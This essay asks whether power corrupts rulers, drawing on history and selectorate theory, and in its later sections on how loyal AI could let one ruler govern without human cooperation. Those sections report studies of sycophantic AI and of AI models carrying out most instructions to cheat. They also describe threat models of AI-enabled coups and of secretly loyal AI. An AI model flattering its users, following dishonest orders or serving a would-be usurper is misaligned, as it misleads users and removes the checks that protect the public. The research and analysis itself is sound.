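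### Personal rule and repression

Political scientists have larger samples but know less about each ruler. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured how much of the power in each dictatorship the leader held personally, and found that repression increased as the leader's share grew.

This does not show that dictators get worse with time, because one dictator may take full control in his second year and another never. It is also unclear how much concentrating power changes the dictator. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists some of the signs that researchers use to measure personal rule, including controlling the security forces, creating a paramilitary group, promoting officers for loyalty and purging the army. These steps make repression easier even if the dictator's feelings about his subjects have not changed.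 Purges also tend to follow failed coups, so fear may lead a dictator both to concentrate power and to repress more.

### Selectorate theory

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, developed a theory that explains much of this behaviour without reference to a ruler's feelings. *The Dictator's Handbook*, on which the Putin essay relies, is based on it. In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the rewards he hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power.

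Suppose two rulers each have 12 million coins to spend. One needs the support of 12 generals and the other needs 3 million voters. Either could spend all the money on clinics worth 10 coins to every person in the country, or divide it among their supporters.

| | Cash for each supporter | Value of the clinics to each supporter | What keeps supporters happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with 12 generals | 1,000,000 | 10 | Cash |
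| Ruler with 3 million voters | 4 | 10 | Clinics |

An autocrat and an elected leader may care equally about the sick, but the autocrat risks a coup if he builds clinics, while the elected leader risks losing an election if he doesn't. Bueno de Mesquita (2007) writes in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* that in such autocracies "bad policy is often good politics for the leadership".

The size of the selectorate affects how loyal supporters are. If a rival could choose his 12 generals from 1,200 officers, a general who helped the rival take power would have only about a 1 percent chance (12 ÷ 1,200) of a lasting place in the new circle. That general has good reason to stay loyal to the current ruler, even if the ruler pays him much less than a million and keeps the difference.

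That surplus is better evidence of what a ruler wants than his repression is, because he doesn't need the surplus to survive. Bueno de Mesquita thinks that Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China were public-spirited, but that most autocrats loot the state. He thinks Mao Zedong wanted to help the poor but had terrible ideas about how to do so. Selten gives a range of 15 to 55 million deaths for the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, so a death toll can be a poor measure of what a ruler intended. Mao's response to bad news is more revealing. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the programme in 1959, Mao dismissed him and pressed on.

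The theory also complicates comparisons of a ruler's early and late years. According to Bueno de Mesquita, autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first two years and considerably less likely afterwards. A new autocrat may therefore behave like a democratic leader until his position is secure. If he is mild in his first year and brutal in his fifth, a historian might wrongly conclude that power corrupted him, when he had only been waiting until he could be brutal safely.

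But the theory can't show that values don't matter, because it assumes that all leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as they can. By the theory's logic, the good deeds of democratic leaders are weak evidence of kindness, since voters would remove leaders who behaved otherwise.

### Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he supported better schools and public works for the unemployed. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

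In the Congo, Leopold II set quotas for rubber and had a private army, the Force Publique, enforce them. He paid its soldiers low salaries plus commissions. They beat, maimed and killed people who fell short, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. A Danish missionary quoted a soldier who excused a killing by saying "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber". Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates of up to ten million dead, but nobody had counted the population beforehand, and it is hard to separate killings from deaths by hunger and disease.

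Since Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, a general loss of empathy can't explain why he treated them so differently. Power could have lowered his concern for everyone while Belgian institutions hid the effect, but the comparison gives no evidence that it did. Before he acquired the Congo, he had already complained about the limits on his power in Belgium and tried to get colonies elsewhere. This earlier ambition suggests that his conduct in the Congo fits a lack of restraints better than a change in his values.

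Bueno de Mesquita credits the difference to institutions. He argues that Leopold needed the support of parliament and its voters in Belgium, but only of the men with guns in the Congo. This argument is weaker for Belgium than for the Congo. Early in the reign only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, so most of the workers who gained from the reforms had no vote to offer in return. Ministers and fear of unrest may have done more than the king to bring about the reforms. Bueno de Mesquita also uses energy consumption to argue that Leopold strengthened Belgium's economic growth, but in the equation he prints, energy use grows half as fast during Leopold's reign as in other years. In *Getting the Context Right in Quantitative Historical Analysis*, Møller and Skaaning (2024) criticise another study he co-wrote, on the medieval dispute between popes and kings over appointing bishops,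 for misunderstanding the historical context.

Greed explains why Leopold wanted the rubber, and the commissions paid to his agents explain much of how they got it. But he was presumably greedy in Belgium too, so greed can explain the contrast between his rule there and in the Congo only in combination with his lack of accountability in the Congo. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because although Leopold never visited the Congo, the American George Washington Williams inspected it himself and reported what he found in an open letter to the king in 1890, before the rubber trade reached its height.

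Racism is harder to rule out as a cause of Leopold's misrule. Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese, yet he too relied on a small circle of supporters, stole on a vast scale and left his people poor. His rule shows that someone could misgovern the Congo without racism, but it doesn't show that racism made no difference to Leopold. Bueno de Mesquita attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to Mobutu and millions to Leopold, and racism could account for part of that gap.

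Lowes and Montero (2021) point out in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that all the other colonial powers gave private companies the right to extract resources, and that in Africa these arrangements involved violence. Several of those governments answered to voters at home, but the Africans the companies exploited had no vote. Accountability seems to protect mainly the people a ruler is accountable to. Racism probably helped determine who those people were and made it easier for Europeans to ignore everyone else.

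### Secure and insecure rulers

If fear of losing power drives cruelty, secure rulers should be gentler. The Ottoman sultans fit this fairly well. For generations a new sultan could expect his brothers to fight him for the throne, and Mehmed III had 19 of them strangled when he succeeded in 1595. From 1617 the throne usually went to the oldest male of the dynasty, and sultans mostly confined their brothers to the palace. Killings of brothers became much rarer, though they did not stop altogether, and a change in the sultans' character is unlikely to explain the decline.

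But this concerns how rulers treated rivals, not subjects. A settled succession removes a reason to kill a brother, but it doesn't make overtaxing a village less profitable. No study seems to compare how kings with secure and insecure thrones treated ordinary people while accounting for wars, wealth and the strength of their parliaments.

Dictators also tend to fear their own elites more than the public. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* notes that military and government elites have removed most of the dictators who fell, and that mass uprisings occur in fewer than 4 percent of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule. A dictator who wants to survive therefore has more reason to watch his generals than to terrorise farmers, though he may exploit the farmers to pay the generals.

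Several cases count against a simple link between fear and cruelty. The Shah of Iran was dying of cancer and losing control of the country in 1978. According to Freedman, he worried about his legacy, didn't want to be associated with a civil war, and held back from a full crackdown. Leopold had little to fear from the Congolese, and outside pressure hardly affected his rule there for decades, but he did not become gentler. He still had a financial motive for violence.

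Rulers can also feel threatened when they are safe. By 1937 Joseph Stalin had beaten every organised rival in the Soviet Union, yet over the next two years his police shot nearly 700,000 people. He may have believed in plots that didn't exist, or wanted to destroy anyone who might oppose him later. If he felt threatened, his conduct fits Guinote's evidence that powerful people are harsher when they feel insecure.

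### Russian serf owners

Serf owners were rulers on a small scale. Until 1861 a Russian landowner could flog his serfs, send them to the army and, for much of that time, sell them or exile them to Siberia. From 1767 serfs could not lawfully petition the monarch against their owners. Many nobles inherited their serfs, so they should have been selected for ruthlessness much less than dictators were. But they grew up expecting this power, so there is no clear earlier period with which to compare their behavior as owners.

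We would expect an owner who harms people for gain to demand more from them when he needs money, but to avoid crippling workers he depends on. We would expect one who harms them for its own sake to do it even when it is against his interests. Most of the burden on serfs fits the first pattern. Owners made serfs work their fields unpaid or make regular cash payments, and by the late 1850s nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs, so many owners were short of money. An owner who demanded an extra day's work to pay his debts cared more about his estate than about the serf, but he didn't necessarily want the serf to suffer.

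Darya Saltykova fits the second pattern. She tortured servants, most of them women and girls, often over badly washed floors, and a court found her guilty of killing 38 people. She lost a worker with each death. The known killings seem to date from after her husband's death, when she had sole charge of the household. Power may have changed her, or her husband may have restrained her while he was alive. Officials dismissed her serfs' complaints for years, until two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great in 1762.

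Cases like hers are rare in the records, but serfs had so few ways to complain that less extreme cruelty would mostly have gone unrecorded. Some abuse also fits neither pattern. An owner who forced a maid to sleep with him made no money from it and may not have cared whether she suffered. He used her for his own pleasure, and becoming richer or safer would not have removed that motive.

Most of the harm that serf owners did is evidence of low concern for serfs rather than a wish to hurt them. It is weak evidence that ownership reduced their concern, since nobles without serfs might have acted the same way in their place. A historian could test this by using letters and estate accounts to compare how heirs changed after they inherited with how brothers who received little changed over the same years.

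### Missing rulers and unreliable witnesses

Historians know most about rulers who lasted. Patrice Lumumba became the Congo's first elected prime minister in June 1960, and his enemies murdered him the following January. Bueno de Mesquita points out that nobody can know whether Lumumba was a real democrat or would have become another dictator. If gentle rulers tend to fall early, those still in power after 20 years will be harsher on average even if none of them changed in office. Some arrogant rulers also ruin themselves quickly, which would make those who remain less harsh on average.

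Accounts of these rulers often come from their enemies or dependants. Tacitus and Suetonius wrote about Nero after his dynasty had fallen, when they could attack his reputation safely, while courtiers of living kings had strong reasons to praise them. Physical and commercial records are harder to slant. The campaigner Edmund Morel worked out partly from trade records that Leopold was using slave labour in the Congo, because vast riches were reaching Belgium and almost nothing but weapons was going back.

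No ruler in these comparisons had fully secure power. Mobutu fell after people learned he was dying, because his soldiers could no longer count on him to look after them. Leopold was also terminally ill when he gave up the Congo, and by then the evidence of atrocities was too strong to deny. He had been about as unconstrained by the people he ruled as anyone in this history, but he still had to answer to the Belgian parliament and foreign opinion.

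## How AI would change a ruler's situation

Like Leopold and Mobutu, who relied on soldiers, all past rulers needed people to fight and work for them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need.

### Ruling without people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Because he needs them, they all have a little power over him. Forethought argues that AI systems more capable than the best human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, could replace these people. Whoever controlled the training of these systems could make them loyal to one person. The ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

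In terms of selectorate theory, the coalition whose support a ruler needs would shrink to almost nobody. The ruler with 12 generals could dismiss them and spend all 12 million coins as he liked.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *46*), Davidson described a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread through so many parts of society that the soldiers handed power to a more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the society they ruled, and they needed other people's cooperation for the country to function well. With sufficiently powerful AI, they might have replaced those people instead of giving up power.

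Ordinary workers would lose their leverage too. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that everyone now has labour to sell, and nobody can take that from them. If machines did all the valuable work, strikes would no longer put pressure on a ruler. This could happen without the country looking like a dictatorship. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, nobody has a job and voters elect whoever promises the best handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

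A ruler with AI might still depend on somebody. Forethought doesn't expect AI to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because there will be pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. Developers could also make a system secretly loyal to someone else, so a ruler who had replaced his generals with AI might then fear his engineers. He could need almost nobody's help and still feel unsafe, which, going by Guinote's evidence, would tend to make him harsher.

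### Refusal, contact, wealth and time in office

If the machines were fully loyal, nobody could refuse the ruler's orders. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay a plan or leak it. Forethought calls this reluctance "a crucial check on power". Davidson says that leaders who need human helpers have to offer them plausible justifications. A ruler therefore has to consider how a plan will look to other people, which is a kind of perspective-taking even if he does it only for his own benefit, but he could skip this if he relied on machines instead.

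It is less clear whether he would develop the contempt for subordinates that Kipnis described. If he gave most of his orders to machines, he would have fewer obedient people to despise, though he might still use the machines to threaten everyone else.

He would also have little reason to meet his subjects, and if Magee and Smith are right, needing them so little would make him feel distant from them. Yet with AI-assisted surveillance, he might know more about them than any king ever did. He could learn from purchase records that a family had stopped buying meat without ever having to face the parents, and knowing about their hardship would not necessarily make him feel for them.

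Governments that get their money from natural resources rather than taxes tend to become less accountable to citizens. Forethought compares AI to oil, and revenue from AI could have the same effect. But material abundance would also remove a motive for exploitation. Leopold wanted rubber, and indebted Russian nobles wanted more work from their serfs. A ruler whose machines produced everything he wanted would gain nothing material by forcing people to work, and helping them would require little sacrifice.

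His rule could also last much longer. Hadshar pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals, which a single world power would not have. Forethought suggests that leaders could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Most of the proposed ways power changes people would have more time to work, including the growing contempt Kipnis described and the long neglect of concerns that don't serve current goals. The West Bengal politicians, by comparison, had mostly served a single five-year term. If the machines kept to the goals the ruler gave them at the start instead of following his latest wishes, later changes in his character might do less harm, but his early mistakes would be harder to correct.

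### Advice that flatters

Rulers have always had flatterers, and a ruler who replaced his advisers with AI might still be flattered. Many AI systems are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

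Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an endorsing one.

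Like many power-priming studies, these experiments lacked a neutral group, so flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If this explains the effect, flattery works a little like power is supposed to, by making the user less likely to think about the other person. It could do this without making the user care less, since someone who hasn't been reminded of a friend's hurt feelings may still care about them.

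In one of the experiments, some participants thought the reply came from a person and others knew it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from a person trusted it more, but flattery had about the same effect in both groups on how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends. A flattering AI might therefore be no worse for a ruler than a flattering courtier, but it could do more damage if it replaced the one adviser who argued with him.

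### Weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattering and neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no assigned AI. The neutral version used a second AI step to remove approving language. People with the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives afterward than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but they didn't spend less time with others.

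In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI, compared with one with the neutral AI, did not reduce perspective-taking or increase blame of the other person. This result makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two teams measured different things, and a person can understand a friend's view and still refuse to apologise.

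The most worrying result, when applied to a ruler, is that participants felt only slightly more understood by people than by the flattering AI. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. If a machine could make a ruler feel nearly as well understood as people do, he might stop depending on his subjects even for the love and admiration that Emerson's theory counts as needs.

Users may also choose a flattering AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

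Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic by default. Instructing them to prioritise accuracy reduced this in all eight, but it also made most of them worse at giving support when it was warranted. A ruler could therefore get franker advice by asking for it, though he might not want to.

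### Advice that improves judgment

Flattery doesn't always make decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then made their decision. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it.

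Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using the AI, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the AI to push people further apart. A version instructed to flatter more reduced the benefit, but it still did not leave people further apart than they were without AI.

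Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments the AI provides. A ruler who had spent years among courtiers might be good at allowing for flattery, or bad at it if he had come to believe he deserved the praise.

But people's choices can converge without becoming more moral. Suppose one person plans to give a stranger 10 coins and another plans to give 50. If they talk to an AI and then give 20 and 40, their choices have converged, but the stranger paired with the more generous person is worse off, and the average gift is still 30 coins. The experiment is good evidence that imperfect advice can improve judgment, but much weaker evidence that it makes people care more.

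AI can also correct false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This could help a well-meaning but misguided ruler, as Mao may have been.

The evidence on advice about honesty is less encouraging. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people could earn more by lying about a die roll. Advice from GPT-2, an early language model, made no difference when it encouraged honesty, but made people lie more when it encouraged lying, even if they knew it came from AI. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) suggests that people use advice to lie as an excuse for what they already wanted to do. Current models write far more persuasively than GPT-2, so their arguments for honesty might have some effect, but people can use even poorly argued advice as an excuse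 to lie.

### Handing over the dirty work

A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would give it orders as well as ask it for advice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when a machine does the cheating for them. In the first experiment, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a machine to do it. A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same:

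| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average (10 × 3.5) and a complete cheat 60 cents, so most of the people with the dial gave up full honesty for an average gain of 25 cents or less. The dial had seven settings, and some people may have wanted to cheat only a little. But the first experiment assigned people to the methods at random, so a difference in character can't easily explain the pattern.

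Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing their own dishonesty, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The participants had only just started using the machine, so the results fit the view that a restraint disappeared better than the view that their values changed.

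A ruler could do the same by ordering his machines to keep a province quiet without saying how. Leopold's quotas and commissions also left the methods to his agents, but those agents were people, and people sometimes refuse orders.

### How often machines refuse

In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language for a person or an AI model. In the die task, participants asked people and AI models to cheat about equally often. But across the die task and a tax task, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing meant losing money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task, in which cheating took money from the Red Cross.

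Differences in refusal rates compound when an order needs several parties to comply. Suppose three officials must each agree to carry out an order, and each would do so 40 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). With three machines that each comply 95 percent of the time, also deciding independently, it succeeds about 86 percent of the time.

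Real officials don't decide independently, and many are too frightened to refuse. Leopold's soldiers may have feared for their lives, while the people in the die task risked only a small payment. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often a dictator's subordinates would refuse. Machines may not decide independently either, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to obey or refuse together. If its developers had trained the model well, those copies could be a stronger check on a ruler than frightened conscripts.

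Köbis and colleagues found that adding warnings made the models less obedient. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness was less effective. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the exact rates will have changed. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove the warnings, which is why Forethought wants developers to build in limits before anyone has that much control.

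Delegation can also improve behaviour. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fernández Domingos and colleagues in which delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 percent of Köbis and colleagues' own participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

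### From ordinary users to a ruler

These experiments randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI, so they can show that flattery and easy delegation affect people with ordinary cares. The human-nature floor depends on those cares. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, so there is no obvious reason a ruler would be immune.

The size of the effect on a ruler is much harder to guess. Most participants had friends who would tell them they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery didn't affect people with weaker social ties more, which is mildly reassuring. But even a fairly lonely American meets colleagues and shopkeepers who don't have to agree with her. We can also learn little from 12 conversations over three weeks about how praise would affect a man who hears it every day for 40 years.

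The participants had no power over the people they discussed, either. A user who refuses to apologise may lose a friend, which might eventually make her reconsider, but a ruler who refuses to make amends to a village may never learn what the villagers think of him. Researchers could test whether power and flattery worsen each other's effects by giving the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' payment game a flattering, neutral or critical AI adviser. They could then measure how much the leaders took from their followers and, some months later, how much concern the leaders felt for other people.

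## Would secure, AI-enabled rule make a ruler worse or better?

A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would need very few people and might eventually have no one to fear. Pessimists think he would gradually lose whatever care for others he began with, while optimists think he would lose the main reasons rulers have had for treating people badly. The two sides mostly agree about his circumstances but disagree about why people care for others and whether they keep caring when nothing obliges them to.

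### The erosion argument

The pessimists' argument has three premises:

1. People keep caring about others because they need them and have to answer to them.
2. Ruling through AI removes both the need and the accountability.
3. Once a ruler's care has gone, nothing restores it.

If all three are true, every such ruler eventually stops caring, and his initial kindness affects only how long that takes. The human-nature floor would then fail, because it depends on him still caring.

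Powerful people clearly behave differently when they need others and have to answer to them. Brazilian mayors gained more from office in towns without a local radio station, and Leopold II treated Belgians far better than the Congolese, who had no say in his rule. But a mayor who steals when nobody is watching may feel the same about the townspeople as one who is too afraid of getting caught to steal.

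Studies that come closer to measuring care disagree. Students who felt powerful reported less compassion for a distressed stranger, apparently because they were less interested in getting to know one. That fits the premise, though those students may always have cared less about strangers. But rich Dutch households, which needed their neighbours less than poor ones did, forwarded more misdelivered envelopes. After a term in office, village politicians in West Bengal gave a stranger about as much as newcomers did, even though the women among them cheated more at dice. The failed replications of the priming experiments don't support either side, since writing an essay about power doesn't change how much people need others.

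People may also learn to care about others because they need them, and keep caring after they no longer do. A ruler who takes power at 55 has depended on parents, friends and colleagues until then, and the habits he formed might last for the rest of his life. Nobody has studied people who went for decades without needing anyone, because there have been hardly any.

It is more plausible that a ruler would lose concern for strangers than for people he loves. Most people's concern for strangers is already fairly weak, and nearly all of a ruler's subjects are strangers to him. He could still love his daughter while losing what little interest he had in a province he never visits.

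### What a ruler would still need

AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers, but a ruler might still want people to admire him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the forum LessWrong, writes in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that Putin probably loves the adoration and respect he can demand, but that neither requires his admirers to suffer, and that their suffering may even spoil his enjoyment slightly. If so, a ruler's vanity would protect people somewhat, since he could easily win real admiration by improving their lives.

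But a ruler can also order people to applaud, and many dictators have settled for that. With enough control over what people read and hear, he might even get sincere admiration without earning it.

Accountability would disappear only if the AI obeyed the ruler without limits. If its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders, and he couldn't retrain it, he would still face a check on his power. The second premise, that accountability would disappear, therefore depends on how the AI is built.

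If several rulers each had their own AI, they would have to worry about one another, but this might do little for their subjects. Keeping up in an arms race would leave each ruler less money for hospitals, and a rival's army would give him no reason to care about pensioners.

### Whether lost care could return

The argument depends heavily on the claim that a ruler who stops caring about others never starts again. Suppose a ruler who cares about others has a 5 percent chance of ceasing to care in any decade. He might use AI to extend his life, so his rule could last centuries. If he never regains that care, the chance that he still cares is 60 percent after a century (0.95¹⁰) and 8 percent after 500 years (0.95⁵⁰), and it keeps falling towards zero.

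Now suppose that a ruler who has stopped caring has a 1 percent chance per decade of starting again. The chance that he cares then levels off:

long-run chance of caring = chance of regaining care ÷ (chance of losing it + chance of regaining it) = 1 ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 17%

If a ruler were as likely to start caring again as to stop, the chance that he is uncaring would level off at 50 percent. So the pessimists' conclusion that every ruler ends up uncaring holds only if recovery is impossible, not just rare.

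There is almost no evidence about the real rates. Nobody has systematically studied whether leaders regain lost concern for others after leaving office. In one experiment, richer people seemed to give more weight to someone's loss after writing about how that person felt, but the effect was smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment.

Still, there are reasons to expect recovery to be less common than loss. If Kipnis was right about how contempt develops, a ruler who relies on threats never gets the evidence that would correct that contempt. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* adds that good people will want to stay good, while people who don't care about others will see no reason to change. A commenter replied that even uncaring people would want the freedom to have new thoughts, some of which might lead them to care, especially as habits formed under pressure and scarcity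 faded.

Care for others could also disappear through a series of changes that each seem sensible. Another commenter on the same post imagined someone repeatedly adjusting his own character, for example to make himself a little harder to blackmail. After a million such changes, he has become a psychopath and is content to be one. He could try to prevent this by requiring his earlier self to agree to any major change. But a safeguard that was too strict would also preserve his faults. An ancient Roman who locked in his values, for example, would have gone on approving of slavery.

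### The argument that secure power improves people

Optimists argue that most people wish others more good than harm, and that most of the cruelty of past rulers came from competition, fear, scarcity and ignorance. A ruler with secure power and very capable AI would face none of these, and could help people with almost no sacrifice. With honest advice and a long time to think, he might also become a better person, as people sometimes do when they are safe and well informed.

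The commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* who expected new thoughts to help holds much the same view. He suggests judging people by how far their empathy exceeds their sadism when they are under no pressure. He guesses that sadism is stronger than empathy in about 1 percent of people. Because psychopaths are more likely to seek and gain power, he raises that estimate to about 10 percent for all-powerful rulers, which would leave about 90 percent who wish people more good than harm. These figures are one person's judgments, and no study has measured how people with nothing to fear feel about others.

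The post itself contains a gloomier guess, that 5 to 50 percent of people would keep hurting others for no practical reason even if they felt perfectly secure. Another commenter objected that this range combines people who want revenge on particular enemies with people who want suffering on a large scale, and put the second group at under 5 percent.

Some historical evidence supports the optimists. Ottoman sultans killed their brothers much less often once the succession was more settled, and a ruler with machines would not share the money troubles of indebted Russian serf owners. The commenter who made the 10 percent estimate also looked at hereditary rulers under fairly little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well, while the others favoured the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. The search was informal, and half is not very reassuring. Another commenter pointed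 out that people like to tell stories about good kings misled by bad advisers, whether or not the stories are true.

AI could probably do more to remove ignorance than any other cause of harm. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries. Officials tried to meet the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled production in the following years, and the party chief killed himself. An honest adviser with access to the farm records could have warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise was absurd.

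### Why security might not help

Pessimists reply that people have usually fared worse the more power their rulers had over them. Leopold's treatment of Belgium and the Congo fits this pattern, though it doesn't show that power changed him.

People can also suffer badly when those in power don't need them. The early United States wanted Native Americans' land much more than their labour, and drove them off it. A ruler whose machines supplied everything he wanted would have less reason to take anyone's land. But he would also have no particular reason to spend his surplus on existing people, and might prefer to create new companions who suited him better.

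Getting honest advice from an AI depends on the ruler wanting it. A very capable AI could probably detect when it was flattering him, so he could get the truth by asking for it. But rulers have often preferred people who agree with them, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a small majority of ordinary users chose to continue with the flattering AI. A ruler who heard mostly praise for decades might come to see himself as more important and other people as less real. He might still learn from a flattering AI, though. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people made better decisions after talking to an AI that mostly argued for their initial view.

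Comfort might also make him complacent. People often reconsider how they treat others after something painful, such as a divorce or a quarrel with an adult child. A ruler with endless entertainment and an AI that prevented or smoothed over every quarrel would have fewer of these experiences. He could ask the AI to make him wiser, but he would have to want that more than the other things he could ask for.

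More knowledge wouldn't necessarily make a ruler care about others. Someone who learns how much a pig suffers may still eat pork. The ruler's moral conclusions might also depend on the AI advising him. An AI with a Christian outlook could lead him to a different morality from one with a utilitarian outlook, and each might truthfully tell him that following its morality would make him happier.

Even a ruler who wanted the best for everyone could do great harm if he were sure he knew what that was. He might force gay people into "conversion therapy" and believe he was helping them. In a democracy, the people he harmed could argue with him in public and help vote him out. Under secure AI-enabled rule, they could influence him only if he chose to listen.

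### Putin after reflection

Habryka similarly argues that a future based on Putin's CEV (what Putin would want if he were wiser, fully informed and secure) would probably be good, and much better than an empty one.

One reason is that he thinks autocracies select their leaders mostly for competence and only slightly for evil, since reaching the top takes a great deal of ability. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would make roughly one person in ten at least as bad. He also thinks foreign leaders are less evil than their reputations, since people tend to see their enemies' leaders as wicked and their own as just.

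In the comments, Thane Ruthenis objected that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorising people gives them a different kind of pleasure from being admired. Ruthenis added that some also like having a group that everyone is allowed to treat cruelly, and that their ideal world might include one for that purpose. Another commenter claimed to know many people like this, including winners of scholarships for "leadership potential" who relish crushing other people's wills.

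Habryka accepts that many people enjoy power and are fairly indifferent to the suffering it causes. But he thinks very few would still want others to suffer after long reflection, and he puts the chance that Putin has such traits at about 3 percent. He doubts that anyone completely lacks concern for others, because most biological traits vary by degree. A commenter replied that the scale could run from compassion, through indifference at zero, to pleasure in others' pain, in which case some people would be below zero.

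One commenter suggested that a sadist really wants the feeling of power, which a machine might give him without any victims. Habryka was sceptical, because the same reasoning would turn every wish into a wish for a feeling. A mother wants her son to be safe, and a machine that only made her feel he was safe wouldn't give her that. Similarly, a tyrant might insist on real victims.

### Habits that outlast the struggle for power

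Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals, and expects he would not want to if he were secure. Critics replied that people who are ruthless for long enough may come to value ruthlessness for its own sake. One argued that Stalin's paranoia prevented a palace coup. If so, he could hardly have dropped it once he had won.

Another commenter claimed that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became much more brutal once nobody could check them. This counts against the optimistic view that security makes rulers better, but these men may have been waiting until they could be brutal safely, or may never have felt secure. Stalin's purges are therefore weak evidence about how a ruler would behave if he knew that nobody could remove him.

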